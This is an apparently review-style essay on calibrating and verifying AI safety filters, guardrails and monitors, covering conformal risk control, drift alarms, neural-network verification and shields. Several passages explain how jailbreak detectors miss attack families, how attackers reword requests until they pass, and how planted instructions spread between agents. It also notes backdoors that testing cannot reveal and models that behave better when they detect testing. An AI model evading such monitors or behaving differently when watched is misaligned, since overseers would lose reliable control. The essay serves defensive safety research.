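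Detectors also miss some kinds of attack almost completely, which the averages don't show. One family, called SAA, adds a fixed template and a string of characters to a harmful request. On Llama-3, MTK usually ranked SAA prompts above harmless ones (AUROC 0.918), but caught only 0.2% of them at the recalibrated threshold. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and would have caught all of them at 7.6%. The SAA scores are clustered just below the threshold, so with a slightly different calibration sample the detector could catch all of these prompts instead of missing nearly all of them. In 11 of the 16 pairs of model and internal detector, at least one sizeable attack family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. At a stricter false-alarm limit of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average.

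An operator who discovers such a gap can try to improve the score. MTK stores 800 malicious examples for comparison, and Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of them with prompts resembling SAA, then recalibrated. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, after the same change, detection fell from 44% to 32% for SAA and from 47% to under 10% for the other families. After any change to the data behind a score, the score therefore needs to be tested again against every known type of attack.

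These figures measure how many attack prompts were caught, not how much harm was prevented. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only three gave help someone could act on.

### New tasks for an agent's guardrail

A change in legitimate work can undermine a calibrated threshold as much as a change in users can. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public guardrail for AI agents that pass messages to one another. DonkeyRail compares an agent's reply with the records that agent retrieved and raises an alert if the texts overlap too much, since copied text may carry a planted instruction to the next agent.

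Xiao calibrated the threshold separately for two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. For each one he collected 192 legitimate replies and set the threshold so that at most three would trigger an alert, and none did. He then gave the agents new request templates and records in new formats. The guardrail now flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (35.9%).

The templates and the record formats changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The calibration set was also less informative than its size suggests, because its 192 replies came from only 24 templates. In an earlier experiment, the calibration and test replies shared templates, and the calibrated threshold raised no false alerts.

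The calibrated threshold also removed most of the guardrail's protection. Nineteen of Luna's replies carried a planted instruction that two later agents then followed. The guardrail caught 11 of these at its default threshold and one at the calibrated threshold. Half of the legitimate tasks asked the agent to quote a record or reuse it as a template, so a high overlap was what the user wanted. Recalibrating on the new templates could bring the false alerts back under the limit, but no threshold on this score can separate an authorised quotation from a dangerous copy.

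### Attackers who react to the threshold

Ordinary users change for reasons unrelated to λ, but attackers respond to it. An attacker who rewords a blocked request until it passes produces requests that depend on the filter. These requests are not exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the filter's past misses are a poor guide to its future ones.

Suppose the filter misses 1% of harmful requests. An attacker who tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the attacker publishes the successful wording and others copy it, the miss rate on those copies is 100%. The calibration was correct for the requests it covered, but it doesn't limit the miss rate on the copies.

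Recalibrating on the new attack helps until attackers find another. The operator therefore needs a steady supply of recent, labelled attacks, and even then the guarantee covers only attackers who don't adapt further. Tehabsim and colleagues left adaptive attackers out of their study, so the detection rates they report are for published attacks that nobody had tuned to evade the detectors.

A limit on false alarms is more reliable when attackers change their requests, because it depends only on harmless requests. A monitor can therefore stay within that limit while missing every attack.

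### A new model behind an old threshold

Some filters are probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of the chatbot's language model. A probe takes little compute to run, but when the developer updates the model, the activations change and so do the probe's scores.

Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in an updated model without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets, making 18 comparisons. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. They counted the nine updates involved in these 11 comparisons as damaging.

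Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, with the version trained to follow instructions raised the false-alarm rate the most, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911, and no damaging update changed it by more than that. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts, up from 40%, because it was flagging more prompts overall, both harmful and harmless.

The next release of Mistral's instruction-following model had the opposite effect. False alarms fell to about 5% of their former level, and detection fell from 74% to 37%. The AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, about as little as in the first case. An operator who monitored only the AUROC could not have told whether the filter was blocking too much or missing half of what it used to catch.

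Six of the seven updates in the first part of the study did damage, and most of these turned a base model into an instruction-following one. In the second part, which mainly covered updates to models that already followed instructions, three of nine did damage. The kind of update may not explain this difference, because the two parts also used different input formats. A change in version number is a poor guide to how much an update will affect the false-alarm rate. Moving from the base version of Llama-3 to that of Llama-3.1 more than tripled the rate, while four later steps in the training of two other models changed it by less than a quarter.

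Most of the change in false alarms came from a change in the average and spread of the harmless scores. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations makes the same threshold flag 15%. Shire and Kim compared the actual change in false alarms with the change predicted from the new average and spread alone. The two agreed within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the 63 comparisons set aside for this test. When the prediction used the new average but the old spread, the figure was 73%.

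Strict false-alarm limits are more fragile, because the same shift in scores has a larger relative effect far out in the tail. On the bell curve, raising the scores by half a standard deviation multiplies a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.4 and a 5% rate by 2.5. In the experiments, 11 comparisons were damaging with a 1% limit and 6 with a 5% limit.

After a model update, the operator can restore the false-alarm rate by running the harmless prompts kept from calibration through the updated model and picking a new threshold that flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim tried this on the nine comparisons in the first part of their study, and the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. This requires no new labelling, because a harmless prompt remains harmless when the model changes.

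The new threshold restores only the false-alarm rate. In the Mistral example, detection dropped to 35%, slightly below the 40% before the update. An operator who wants to limit misses has to do the same with stored harmful prompts. Shire and Kim also matched the observed rate to the target without allowing for sampling error, so their thresholds have no formal guarantee. An operator can get one by applying conformal risk control or an upper confidence bound to the new scores, as long as the stored prompts still resemble real traffic. Prompts from a curated collection would bring back the problem that Tehabsim and colleagues found.

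The new threshold can also be set on live traffic, which is mostly harmless, so that the filter flags the same share of messages as before, but this works only if the share of harmful messages stays the same. Shire and Kim simulated traffic in which that share rose from 1% to 5% at the time of the update. The extra harmful prompts took up most of the permitted flags and pushed the threshold up, which made the filter more permissive, and detection fell to between 20% and 32%.

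### Reweighting old cases when the change is known

Stored prompts become less useful for calibration when the mix of users changes, but an operator who knows how the mix has changed can correct for it. Tibshirani and colleagues adapted conformal prediction to do this in 2019. Their method weights each calibration case by how common that kind of case is now, divided by how common it was in the calibration data.

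The filter described earlier missed one of 900 harmful requests in English and nine of 100 in a second language. If the second language's share of all traffic was also 10% and then grows to 30%, each English request gets a weight of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and each request in the second language gets a weight of 0.3/0.1, or 3. The ten misses then have a total weight of 27.8 out of 1,000, so the expected miss rate rises to 2.8%. To return to 1%, the operator lowers λ until the weighted misses, plus the weight of one imagined future miss, are at most 1% of the total weight. This allows one miss in English and two in the second language.

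If the weights are exactly right, the average guarantee holds for the new traffic. Weighting needs only the old labels and enough unlabelled new traffic to measure the new mix. But it assumes that requests in each language are as likely as before to be harmful, and as likely to go undetected. A new style of attack in English would violate that assumption, because the weights adjust only for language. Unequal weights also reduce the information in the sample. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted requests are as informative as about 690 unweighted ones.

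Exact weights are rarely available when the change is more complicated than a shift between two languages. The usual approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) found that this failed without warning for three of the four safety classifiers tested. The study represented each prompt by the safety classifier's internal activations, a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers. With that much detail, old and new prompts could be separated perfectly, so every old case looked unlike the new ones and received the minimum weight. The weights were therefore all equal, and the old cases kept the same relative importance as before.

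Compressing the lists to 32 numbers raised coverage (how often the set of labels includes the true one) on a collection of real jailbreaks by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for another classifier, ShieldGemma. Leong didn't repeat that measurement on his other types of shift. In his test, all the calibration cases were harmless and all the new ones were labelled harmful. The theory doesn't allow for a change like that, and weighting can't be expected to correct it. But operators seldom know whether a change meets the theory's conditions.

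### An agent that changes its own behaviour

Developers can calculate exact weights when the change comes from the system itself. An AI agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, so when training produces a new policy, the developer can work out how much more or less likely it is than the old one to take each action. Prinster and colleagues use this in conformal policy control, a method for deciding how far an agent may move from a policy known to be safe towards a better but untested one.

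Deploying the least restrictive policy that looks safe on past data has the same flaw as tuning a threshold by trial. When many candidate policies are compared, the chosen one is often a policy whose estimated risk is too low by chance.

#### From the safe policy to a bolder one

Suppose a customer-service agent can pass a complaint to a colleague, offer a voucher, or refund the customer at once. Refunds are wrong half the time, and the other two actions are never wrong. The company accepts wrong refunds in at most 5% of cases. The safe policy leads to wrong refunds in 1% of cases, and the new policy, trained to please customers, would lead to them in 20%.

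| Action | Safe policy | New policy | Ratio of new to safe | Capped policy, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass to a colleague | 70% | 20% | 0.29 | 30.3% |
| Offer a voucher | 28% | 40% | 1.43 | 60.6% |
| Refund at once | 2% | 40% | 20 | 9.1% |

The method first puts a cap, β, on the ratio between the new policy's probability for an action and the safe policy's. Writing π₀ for the safe policy and π for the new one, the capped policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

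min(π(action), β · π₀(action)).

With β = 3, the cap reduces immediate refunds from 40% to three times 2%, or 6%. The three values then add up to 66%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The cap applies to every action if β is below 0.29, which gives the safe policy, and to no action if β is 20 or above, which gives the new policy.

The company next estimates the capped policy's risk from the safe policy's records. Suppose it has 1,000 records, including 20 immediate refunds, ten of which were wrong. The capped policy would make immediate refunds 9.1% of the time instead of 2%, so each immediate-refund record gets a weight of 4.55, and the ten errors have a total weight of 45.5. As in standard conformal risk control, the method adds one imagined future error, here with the largest weight, 4.55. The estimate is (45.5 + 4.55) / (1,000 + 4.55), or 4.98%, which is just within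 the tolerance.

The method starts with the most cautious value of β and increases it in steps until the estimated risk exceeds α, then keeps the previous value. In the example, β = 3.1 gives an estimated risk of 5.1%, so the method would keep β = 3. The company sets only the 5% limit and doesn't have to judge which β is sensible.

Finally, the agent has to act according to the capped policy. With three actions it can use the probabilities in the table, but an agent that writes text has too many possible actions to list, so it uses rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability β · π₀/π, or always if that number is above 1. After a rejection it draws again. With β = 3, it accepts every voucher and every referral to a colleague but only 15% of immediate refunds. If β is small, most draws from the new policy would be rejected, so the agent saves computation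 by drawing from the safe policy and adjusting the acceptance rule.

#### Losses that rise and fall

Standard conformal risk control requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the setting changes, but the risk of a capped policy may rise and fall. A slightly bolder policy might replace a risky action with a safer one, and an even bolder one might introduce something worse. The search from cautious to bold therefore requires every setting up to the chosen one to pass, so the method can't skip a dangerous region and choose a setting beyond it that passes by luck.

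Prinster and colleagues apply the same rule to ordinary thresholds and call it generalised conformal risk control. It chooses the least cautious threshold for which the calibration loss, including the imagined future case, is within tolerance at that threshold and every safer one. The older remedy of Angelopoulos and colleagues is more cautious because it uses each case's worst loss at any safer threshold, and counts these losses together even though they may occur at different thresholds.

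The guarantee is weaker than for losses that move in one direction. For a threshold, it is

expected loss ≤ α + K · ε,

where K is the fastest rate at which any case's loss can change with the threshold, and ε is how far the chosen threshold moves, on average, when one case in the data replaces another. If the choice depends heavily on single cases, the limit is loose. A user who knows K can compensate by calibrating to a stricter α. A loss that jumps at some threshold has no finite K, so the result doesn't cover it.

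For policies the guarantee is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is now the average relative change in β when one record replaces another. K disappears because the cap itself ensures that the policy changes smoothly with β. With a 5% tolerance and a maximum loss of 1, an ε of 0.01 gives a limit of about 6%, while an ε of 0.1 gives 14.5%. The refund example would be sensitive to single records, because all the evidence about errors comes from 20 of the 1,000 cases. A company that quotes the 5% without estimating ε is promising more than the theorem does.

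The theorem also assumes exact weights. These are simple to calculate when all the records come from one safe policy, but an agent that improves repeatedly has records from many policies, each of which depended on earlier results. Calculating the weights exactly then requires going through every possible order of the data, which is impractical. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest possible weight from a sample, so their experiments test an approximation that the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

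#### Three experiments

The first experiment tested the generalised rule for thresholds on medical questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers, and another model split them into separate claims. The system kept only claims whose confidence was above a threshold. The loss was the share of kept claims that were false, which can rise or fall as the threshold moves. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the loss under the rule was at or below every target. The rule also retained at least as many true claims as Learn then Test and the older remedy, and often many more. Part of its advantage over Learn then Test arises because its guarantee holds on average rather than with high probability.

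The other two experiments tested how well the method controls policies. In one, a program used data on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use, and chose which records to learn from next. Prinster and colleagues marked some records as off limits, and these tended to be the ones the program rated most informative. The method kept violations at the 20% tolerance while the program's predictions improved, in some cases becoming more accurate than those of a program with no limit.

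In the last experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial task that imitates the design of biological molecules. A sequence that broke the task's rules counted as a failure. Without the method, the failure rate soon passed 80%. The method held it near the chosen tolerance. With tolerances above 60%, the model also found slightly better sequences than it did without the method, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

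These results support the method for limiting wasted effort, but they provide much less evidence about rare and serious harm. A tolerance of 20% or 60% leaves many failures to learn from, whereas a company with a 0.1% tolerance would have very few in its records, and each would carry a large weight.

#### What the method takes for granted

The user must already have a policy whose risk is within the tolerance, α. Prinster and colleagues point out that any existing policy qualifies if the user sets α high enough, but a higher α gives a weaker guarantee. The records must also come from normal operation, since a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

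Every action the new policy might take must be one that the safe policy sometimes takes. If the safe policy never gives immediate refunds, the cap keeps their probability at zero whatever the value of β, because the cap is β times the safe policy's probability. The agent can therefore do more of what it has occasionally done before, but it can't try something new. Mixing in a little of the safe policy, as Prinster and colleagues suggest, addresses the opposite case, where the new policy no longer takes an action that the safe one does.

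The method corrects for the change in the agent's actions, but it also assumes that the situations the agent meets stay the same. An agent that becomes known for quick refunds may attract people with false claims, and then half will no longer be a fair estimate of how many of its refunds are wrong.

### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

When nobody can predict how the cases will change, the operator can adjust the threshold after each result. Gibbs and Candès introduced this approach, called adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. Their method adjusts the tolerance used in the calculation. A version for the chatbot can adjust λ directly, with a step size γ:

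- after a missed harmful request, lower λ by γ(1 − α);
- after a harmful request that the filter catches, raise λ by γα.

With α = 1% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers λ by 0.0099 and each catch raises it by 0.0001. It takes 99 catches to cancel one miss, so λ settles only when about one harmful request in 100 gets through.

A short calculation gives the guarantee. After T harmful requests, λ has moved down by γ times the number of misses in excess of αT. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so λ can't move much further than that range. Below 0 the filter catches everything and λ rises again, and above 1 it misses everything and λ falls. The total movement is therefore at most 1 + γ, and

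|observed miss rate − α| ≤ (1 + γ) / (γT).

This guarantee holds whatever order the requests arrive in, even if an attacker chooses them. It does not require the requests to be exchangeable, or any knowledge of what changed. But it covers only the long-run average, as Prinster and colleagues note of such methods in general. With γ = 0.01, the bound is about ten percentage points after 1,000 harmful requests and one after 10,000. A larger step makes the average converge sooner but changes λ more after each miss.

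The average can also hide bad periods. The filter might miss hundreds of requests in the week when a new attack appears, then offset those misses by blocking nearly everything the next week. An attacker who keeps finding new wordings can force λ so low that the chatbot is useless to everybody else, even though they can't push the long-run miss rate above the tolerance.

The greatest practical difficulty is getting labels. The operator must learn which requests were harmful soon after they arrive, including those the filter passed. If staff review only blocked requests, they never find the harmful ones the filter missed, and the rule steadily raises λ with no visible sign of a problem. Reviewing a random sample of all traffic avoids this bias, but if one request in a thousand is harmful, 10,000 updates would take about 10 million reviews. The rule suits systems that receive the correct answer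 automatically, such as a program that forecasts electricity demand and gets the actual figure an hour later.

### Alarms for a change that nobody has noticed

An operator without prompt labels can still monitor the scores for changes. Leong tested an alarm based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares recent scores with a stored reference sample. The statistic is the largest difference, across all possible cut-offs, between the share of recent scores below the cut-off and the share of reference scores below it. The alarm sounds when this difference exceeds a limit, which Leong set by running the monitor on 50 streams in which nothing changed.

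He then switched streams of harmless prompts to five kinds of mostly harmful ones, including paraphrases, mixed-language prompts and real jailbreaks. Across four classifiers, the monitor both detected the switch and raised no alarm on an unchanged stream in 694 of 800 runs. When it compared the latest 100 scores with the reference, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the switch. The delay varied with the classifier, and for mixed-language prompts it averaged 32 prompts with one classifier and 94 with Llama Guard.

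A chatbot's traffic seldom changes so abruptly. If harmful requests rise tenfold, from one in a thousand to ten in a thousand, a window of 100 requests contains one harmful request on average instead of a tenth of one, which is far too small a difference for this test to detect. The alarm also doesn't help against attacks that succeed by scoring like harmless requests, since the scores still look normal.

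The monitor's other weakness is false alarms. Their rate rose 5.4-fold when Leong ran it on more varied traffic without resetting its alarm threshold, so that threshold also needs calibrating on representative traffic. Shire and Kim found a similar problem when they used the same kind of test to look for damaging model updates. It flagged 97% of the damaging cases but also 46% of the harmless ones, because scores can change a lot without affecting the share above the safety threshold.

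A better check for a model update is to estimate the change in the false-alarm rate directly. Shire and Kim did this using the average and spread of the stored harmless prompts' scores before and after each update. Their check flagged 92% of the damaging cases and cleared 90% of the others, while a check based on a drop in AUROC flagged 2% of the damaging cases. These checks need no labels beyond the stored ones, but they can't detect a change in users because the stored prompts stay the same.

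Some alarms have a guaranteed limit on the chance of a false alarm. A betting test, for example, starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it on each new score, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. The alarm sounds if the money reaches 20 units. If nothing has changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The guarantee requires knowing exactly what scores look like when nothing has changed, and Leong had to estimate this from 500 prompts. It also doesn't limit how long the test takes to detect a real change, or the harm done in the meantime.

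An alarm shows only that the calibration may be out of date. To restore a 1% limit on misses with high probability, the operator needs at least 299 labelled harmful requests from the new traffic. Until it has them, the operator has to choose a temporary threshold by judgement, for instance by lowering λ and sending the additional flagged requests to human reviewers.

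## What do formal guarantees add, and what do they assume?

A proof doesn't rely on labelled traffic, so it doesn't go out of date when the traffic changes. It covers every input in a described set, including inputs nobody has sent, however often each one occurs. It still holds if attackers send only the hardest inputs in the set.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case of a fault that sampling can miss. Someone can plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, and make it cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Testing won't reveal the backdoor unless the tests include the trigger. But nobody can prove that the model behaves well on every input in a set that contains the trigger, because the trigger makes it misbehave.

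### A small proof worked by hand

Suppose a tiny network scores requests from two features, x1 and x2:

s = ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.5 · ReLU(x2).

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Rewording a certain harmless request can move x1 anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and x2 anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3. The operator uses a threshold of λ = 0.60 and wants to prove that no rewording causes a false alarm. Testing can't prove this, because there are infinitely many combinations of x1 and x2.

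The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

- x1 − x2 lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and ReLU leaves it unchanged.
- 0.5 · ReLU(x2) lies between 0.05 and 0.15.
- The score s therefore lies between 0.15 and 0.65.

The proof fails because 0.65 is above the threshold, even though no rewording reaches 0.60. Both ReLU inputs are always positive, so the score is x1 − 0.5 · x2, and its true maximum is 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55. The method got 0.65 by using x2 = 0.1 in one term and x2 = 0.3 in the other, but a single request has only one value of x2.

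Interval arithmetic never proves a false statement (it is sound), but it can fail to prove a true one (it is incomplete). An operator with no better method would have to raise λ above 0.65 to get a proof. The filter would then miss any harmful request that scores between 0.60 and 0.65.

One way to tighten the bound is to cut the range of x2 into equal pieces and treat each separately. Two pieces give a bound of exactly 0.60, which isn't enough because the filter flags a score of 0.60. Four pieces give 0.575, which proves the claim but takes four calculations. The number of calculations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of 30 inputs into four would produce about 10^18 combinations, so practical tools split ranges only where the bound is too loose.

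Another way is to keep track of which terms share an input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes how to do this with a shape called a zonotope. A zonotope contains every point you can reach by starting at its centre and moving along each of several directions by any amount from −1 to 1. Here x1 = 0.5 + 0.1a and x2 = 0.2 + 0.1b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. Substituting these into the formula gives s = 0.4 + 0.1a − 0.05b. The two effects of x2 partly cancel, and the maximum is exactly 0.55.

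The zonotope is exact here only because neither ReLU input can change sign. If x2 could be negative, the tool would have to consider two formulas separately or cover both with a looser shape. With n such units, there are up to 2^n cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Tools for large networks are therefore usually incomplete to some degree.

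### What tools have proved about neural networks

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool can prove the property, find a counterexample, or fail to decide. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

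The best-known problems concern ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. When researchers first tried to verify the networks, some of the 186 problems took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample is also useful, because it gives engineers an exact situation in which the network breaks the rule.

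Many other problems concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that classify small photographs into ten classes, where every pixel value may change by a few brightness levels out of 255. For each network, α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 photographs.

| Network | Permitted change | Classified correctly | Correct and proven robust | Undecided in time |
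|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2 levels | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard | 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8 levels | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The tool can't establish which network is more robust to changes of two levels. The standard network looks more robust than the wide one, but if every undecided photograph could be proven robust with more time, the figures would be 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wide one. The proofs also cover only changes in brightness within the limit, so they don't apply to a slightly rotated photograph.

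The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its problems date from 2022 and were also used in the 2025 competition. They range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and their inclusion doesn't show that any tool solved them. Difficulty depends on the number of inputs that can vary as well as on network size. The two best tools settled 20 of 21 problems about image-generating networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, but those networks have only five inputs that can vary.

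Text is harder because there are so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier limited to querying a model might have to try every prompt, so a practical proof needs a set of inputs with a compact description. The fixed table of synonyms in the first example of a proof was such a description.

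The competition includes a small text filter of this kind. Its designers took sentences the filter should recognise, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variation into 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around the results, and the tools had to prove that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The filter has only 128 hidden units, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box. An operator could check this with a random sample of paraphrases, but the protection would then be partly statistical.

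For language models themselves, proofs cover much less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds for attention in single layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. Attention is the step that combines information from different words. Bounds on this one step don't limit the text the model produces.

The tools can also be wrong. In the 2026 main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The true number may be higher, since a false claim of proof is detected only when another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker may need only a few hundred lines of code, so people can inspect the checker even if they can't follow the proof.

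Many tools also model the network in exact arithmetic, while the computer running it rounds numbers. A result that clears the threshold by only a millionth might therefore not hold for the program that runs. In the worked example, the true maximum is 0.05 below the threshold, which is far more than rounding could add.

### Specification, world model and verifier

A proof about ACAS Xu covers the advice that a network gives. Whether two aircraft miss each other also depends on how they fly and how their pilots respond. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework for proving things about such outcomes, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

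- The specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The verifier produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification, if the world model is right.

Each part is graded on its own scale by how much safety it would provide if it worked. A level on one scale isn't equivalent to the same level on another.

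| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | None | No numerical guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people can't inspect | The intuitions of human judges | Informal tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, checked against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system that people can't inspect | Standard tests |
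| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proven consistent with the laws of physics | Logical rules with learned definitions of some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
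| 6 | | Comprehensive hand-written rules | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with known coverage after a limited time |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier strong enough for high assurance only at levels 8 to 10. On these scales, the ACAS Xu proofs combine a level 9 verifier with a level 3 specification. A calibrated threshold also comes with a numerical bound, but the bound depends on future cases resembling past ones. The framework would require developers to state that assumption in the world model, where outsiders such as regulators could challenge it.

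Engineers can write a world model by hand for an aircraft controller, but not for an economy. For complex settings, Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a proposal by their co-author Yoshua Bengio to learn a range of theories from data. A neural network learns to produce theories in proportion to how probable they are given the data. The system can then average an action's risk over these theories.

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the chance that an action causes serious harm is 0.01% under the first, 0.1% under the second and 50% under the third. The average, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is about 0.52%, and nearly all of it comes from the third theory. If the limit is 0.1%, the system blocks the action, even though the chance of harm is below the limit under the most probable theory.

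The network only approximates these probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to approach the correct values as the network grows or trains longer, but that doesn't establish how close it is at any given time. If the network misses the third theory, the estimated risk falls to about 0.02% and the action goes ahead. The average is also misleading if none of the theories is close to the truth.

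### Shields: checking each action before it happens

A proof can protect people from a system that is too complicated to verify. A simple program, called a shield, checks each action the system proposes and blocks any that would take the system outside a set of states proven safe. The proof is about those states, so it holds however the system chooses its actions.

Suppose a warehouse robot travels at v metres per second towards a shelf d metres away, and its brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second. It then needs at most v²/4 metres to stop, so the safe set contains every state in which d is at least v²/4. A robot in the safe set can always stay there by braking.

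At 2 metres per second the robot needs 1 metre to stop. If it is 1.30 metres from the shelf, continuing for a tenth of a second would leave 1.10 metres, so the shield allows it. At 1.15 metres, continuing would leave only 0.95 metres, so the shield applies the brakes. The cut-off is calculated, so no collision data is needed to calibrate it.

For more complicated machines, a neural network can define the safe set, but someone then has to verify that network. The 2026 competition included 12 such problems, in which each machine's state had two to six variables. Tools had to check whether every state in the set obeys the safety rules and whether the machine always stays in the set. Three tools settled all 12 problems, and six of the networks failed, so a shield built on one of those six could have let the machine enter an unsafe state.

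A shield is only as reliable as its world model. If the warehouse floor is wet and the robot slows by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2 metres to stop. With the shield intervening at 1.15 metres, the robot would hit the shelf at about 1.3 metres per second.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a backup system when they appear. The backup has to suit the machine, since turning off a moving car's controller could cause a crash. A monitor that detected the robot slipping could lower the robot's speed limit, but it would have to detect the slipping before the robot needed to stop.

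### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several objections to their proposal. One is that harm is hard to define formally. Researchers have proposed theoretical definitions, but applying one can require a very detailed model of the world. For example, whether a chatbot's medical advice hurts someone depends on that person's health and on what they do next. A measurable substitute may track harm well in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises for the substitute.

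They reply that other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what a system should aim for, and that AI could help to propose and criticise definitions. The first point is less convincing for filters, because calibration needs only labelled requests, and reviewers can label requests as harmful one at a time without a general definition.

More practically, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with properties that are easier to specify. Engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything, even though it may be impossible to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. They also suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably can't produce certain pathogens, though such a proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the specification. A proof establishes only that a system meets its specification, which *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research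 priorities for AI safety, calls verification. It distinguishes this from validation, which establishes that the specification and the system meet people's needs.

Another objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For example, it can list a range of actions a person might take, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe for each. As with interval arithmetic, a wider range makes the proof more trustworthy but harder to obtain.

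Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate prediction is possible. But predicting the result of one plan is easier than ruling out harm from every action a system might take. The system's predictions might also come from a model that people can't inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when a model has to describe human behaviour. Their strongest reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

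Small errors in those assumptions add up. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps shows that the system is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in 10,000, that is 90% for 1,000 steps. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, which reduces the figure to 3%. The system may be much safer than the proof can show. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how long a system may run before someone verifies it again. The value of ε has to come from observation or judgement.

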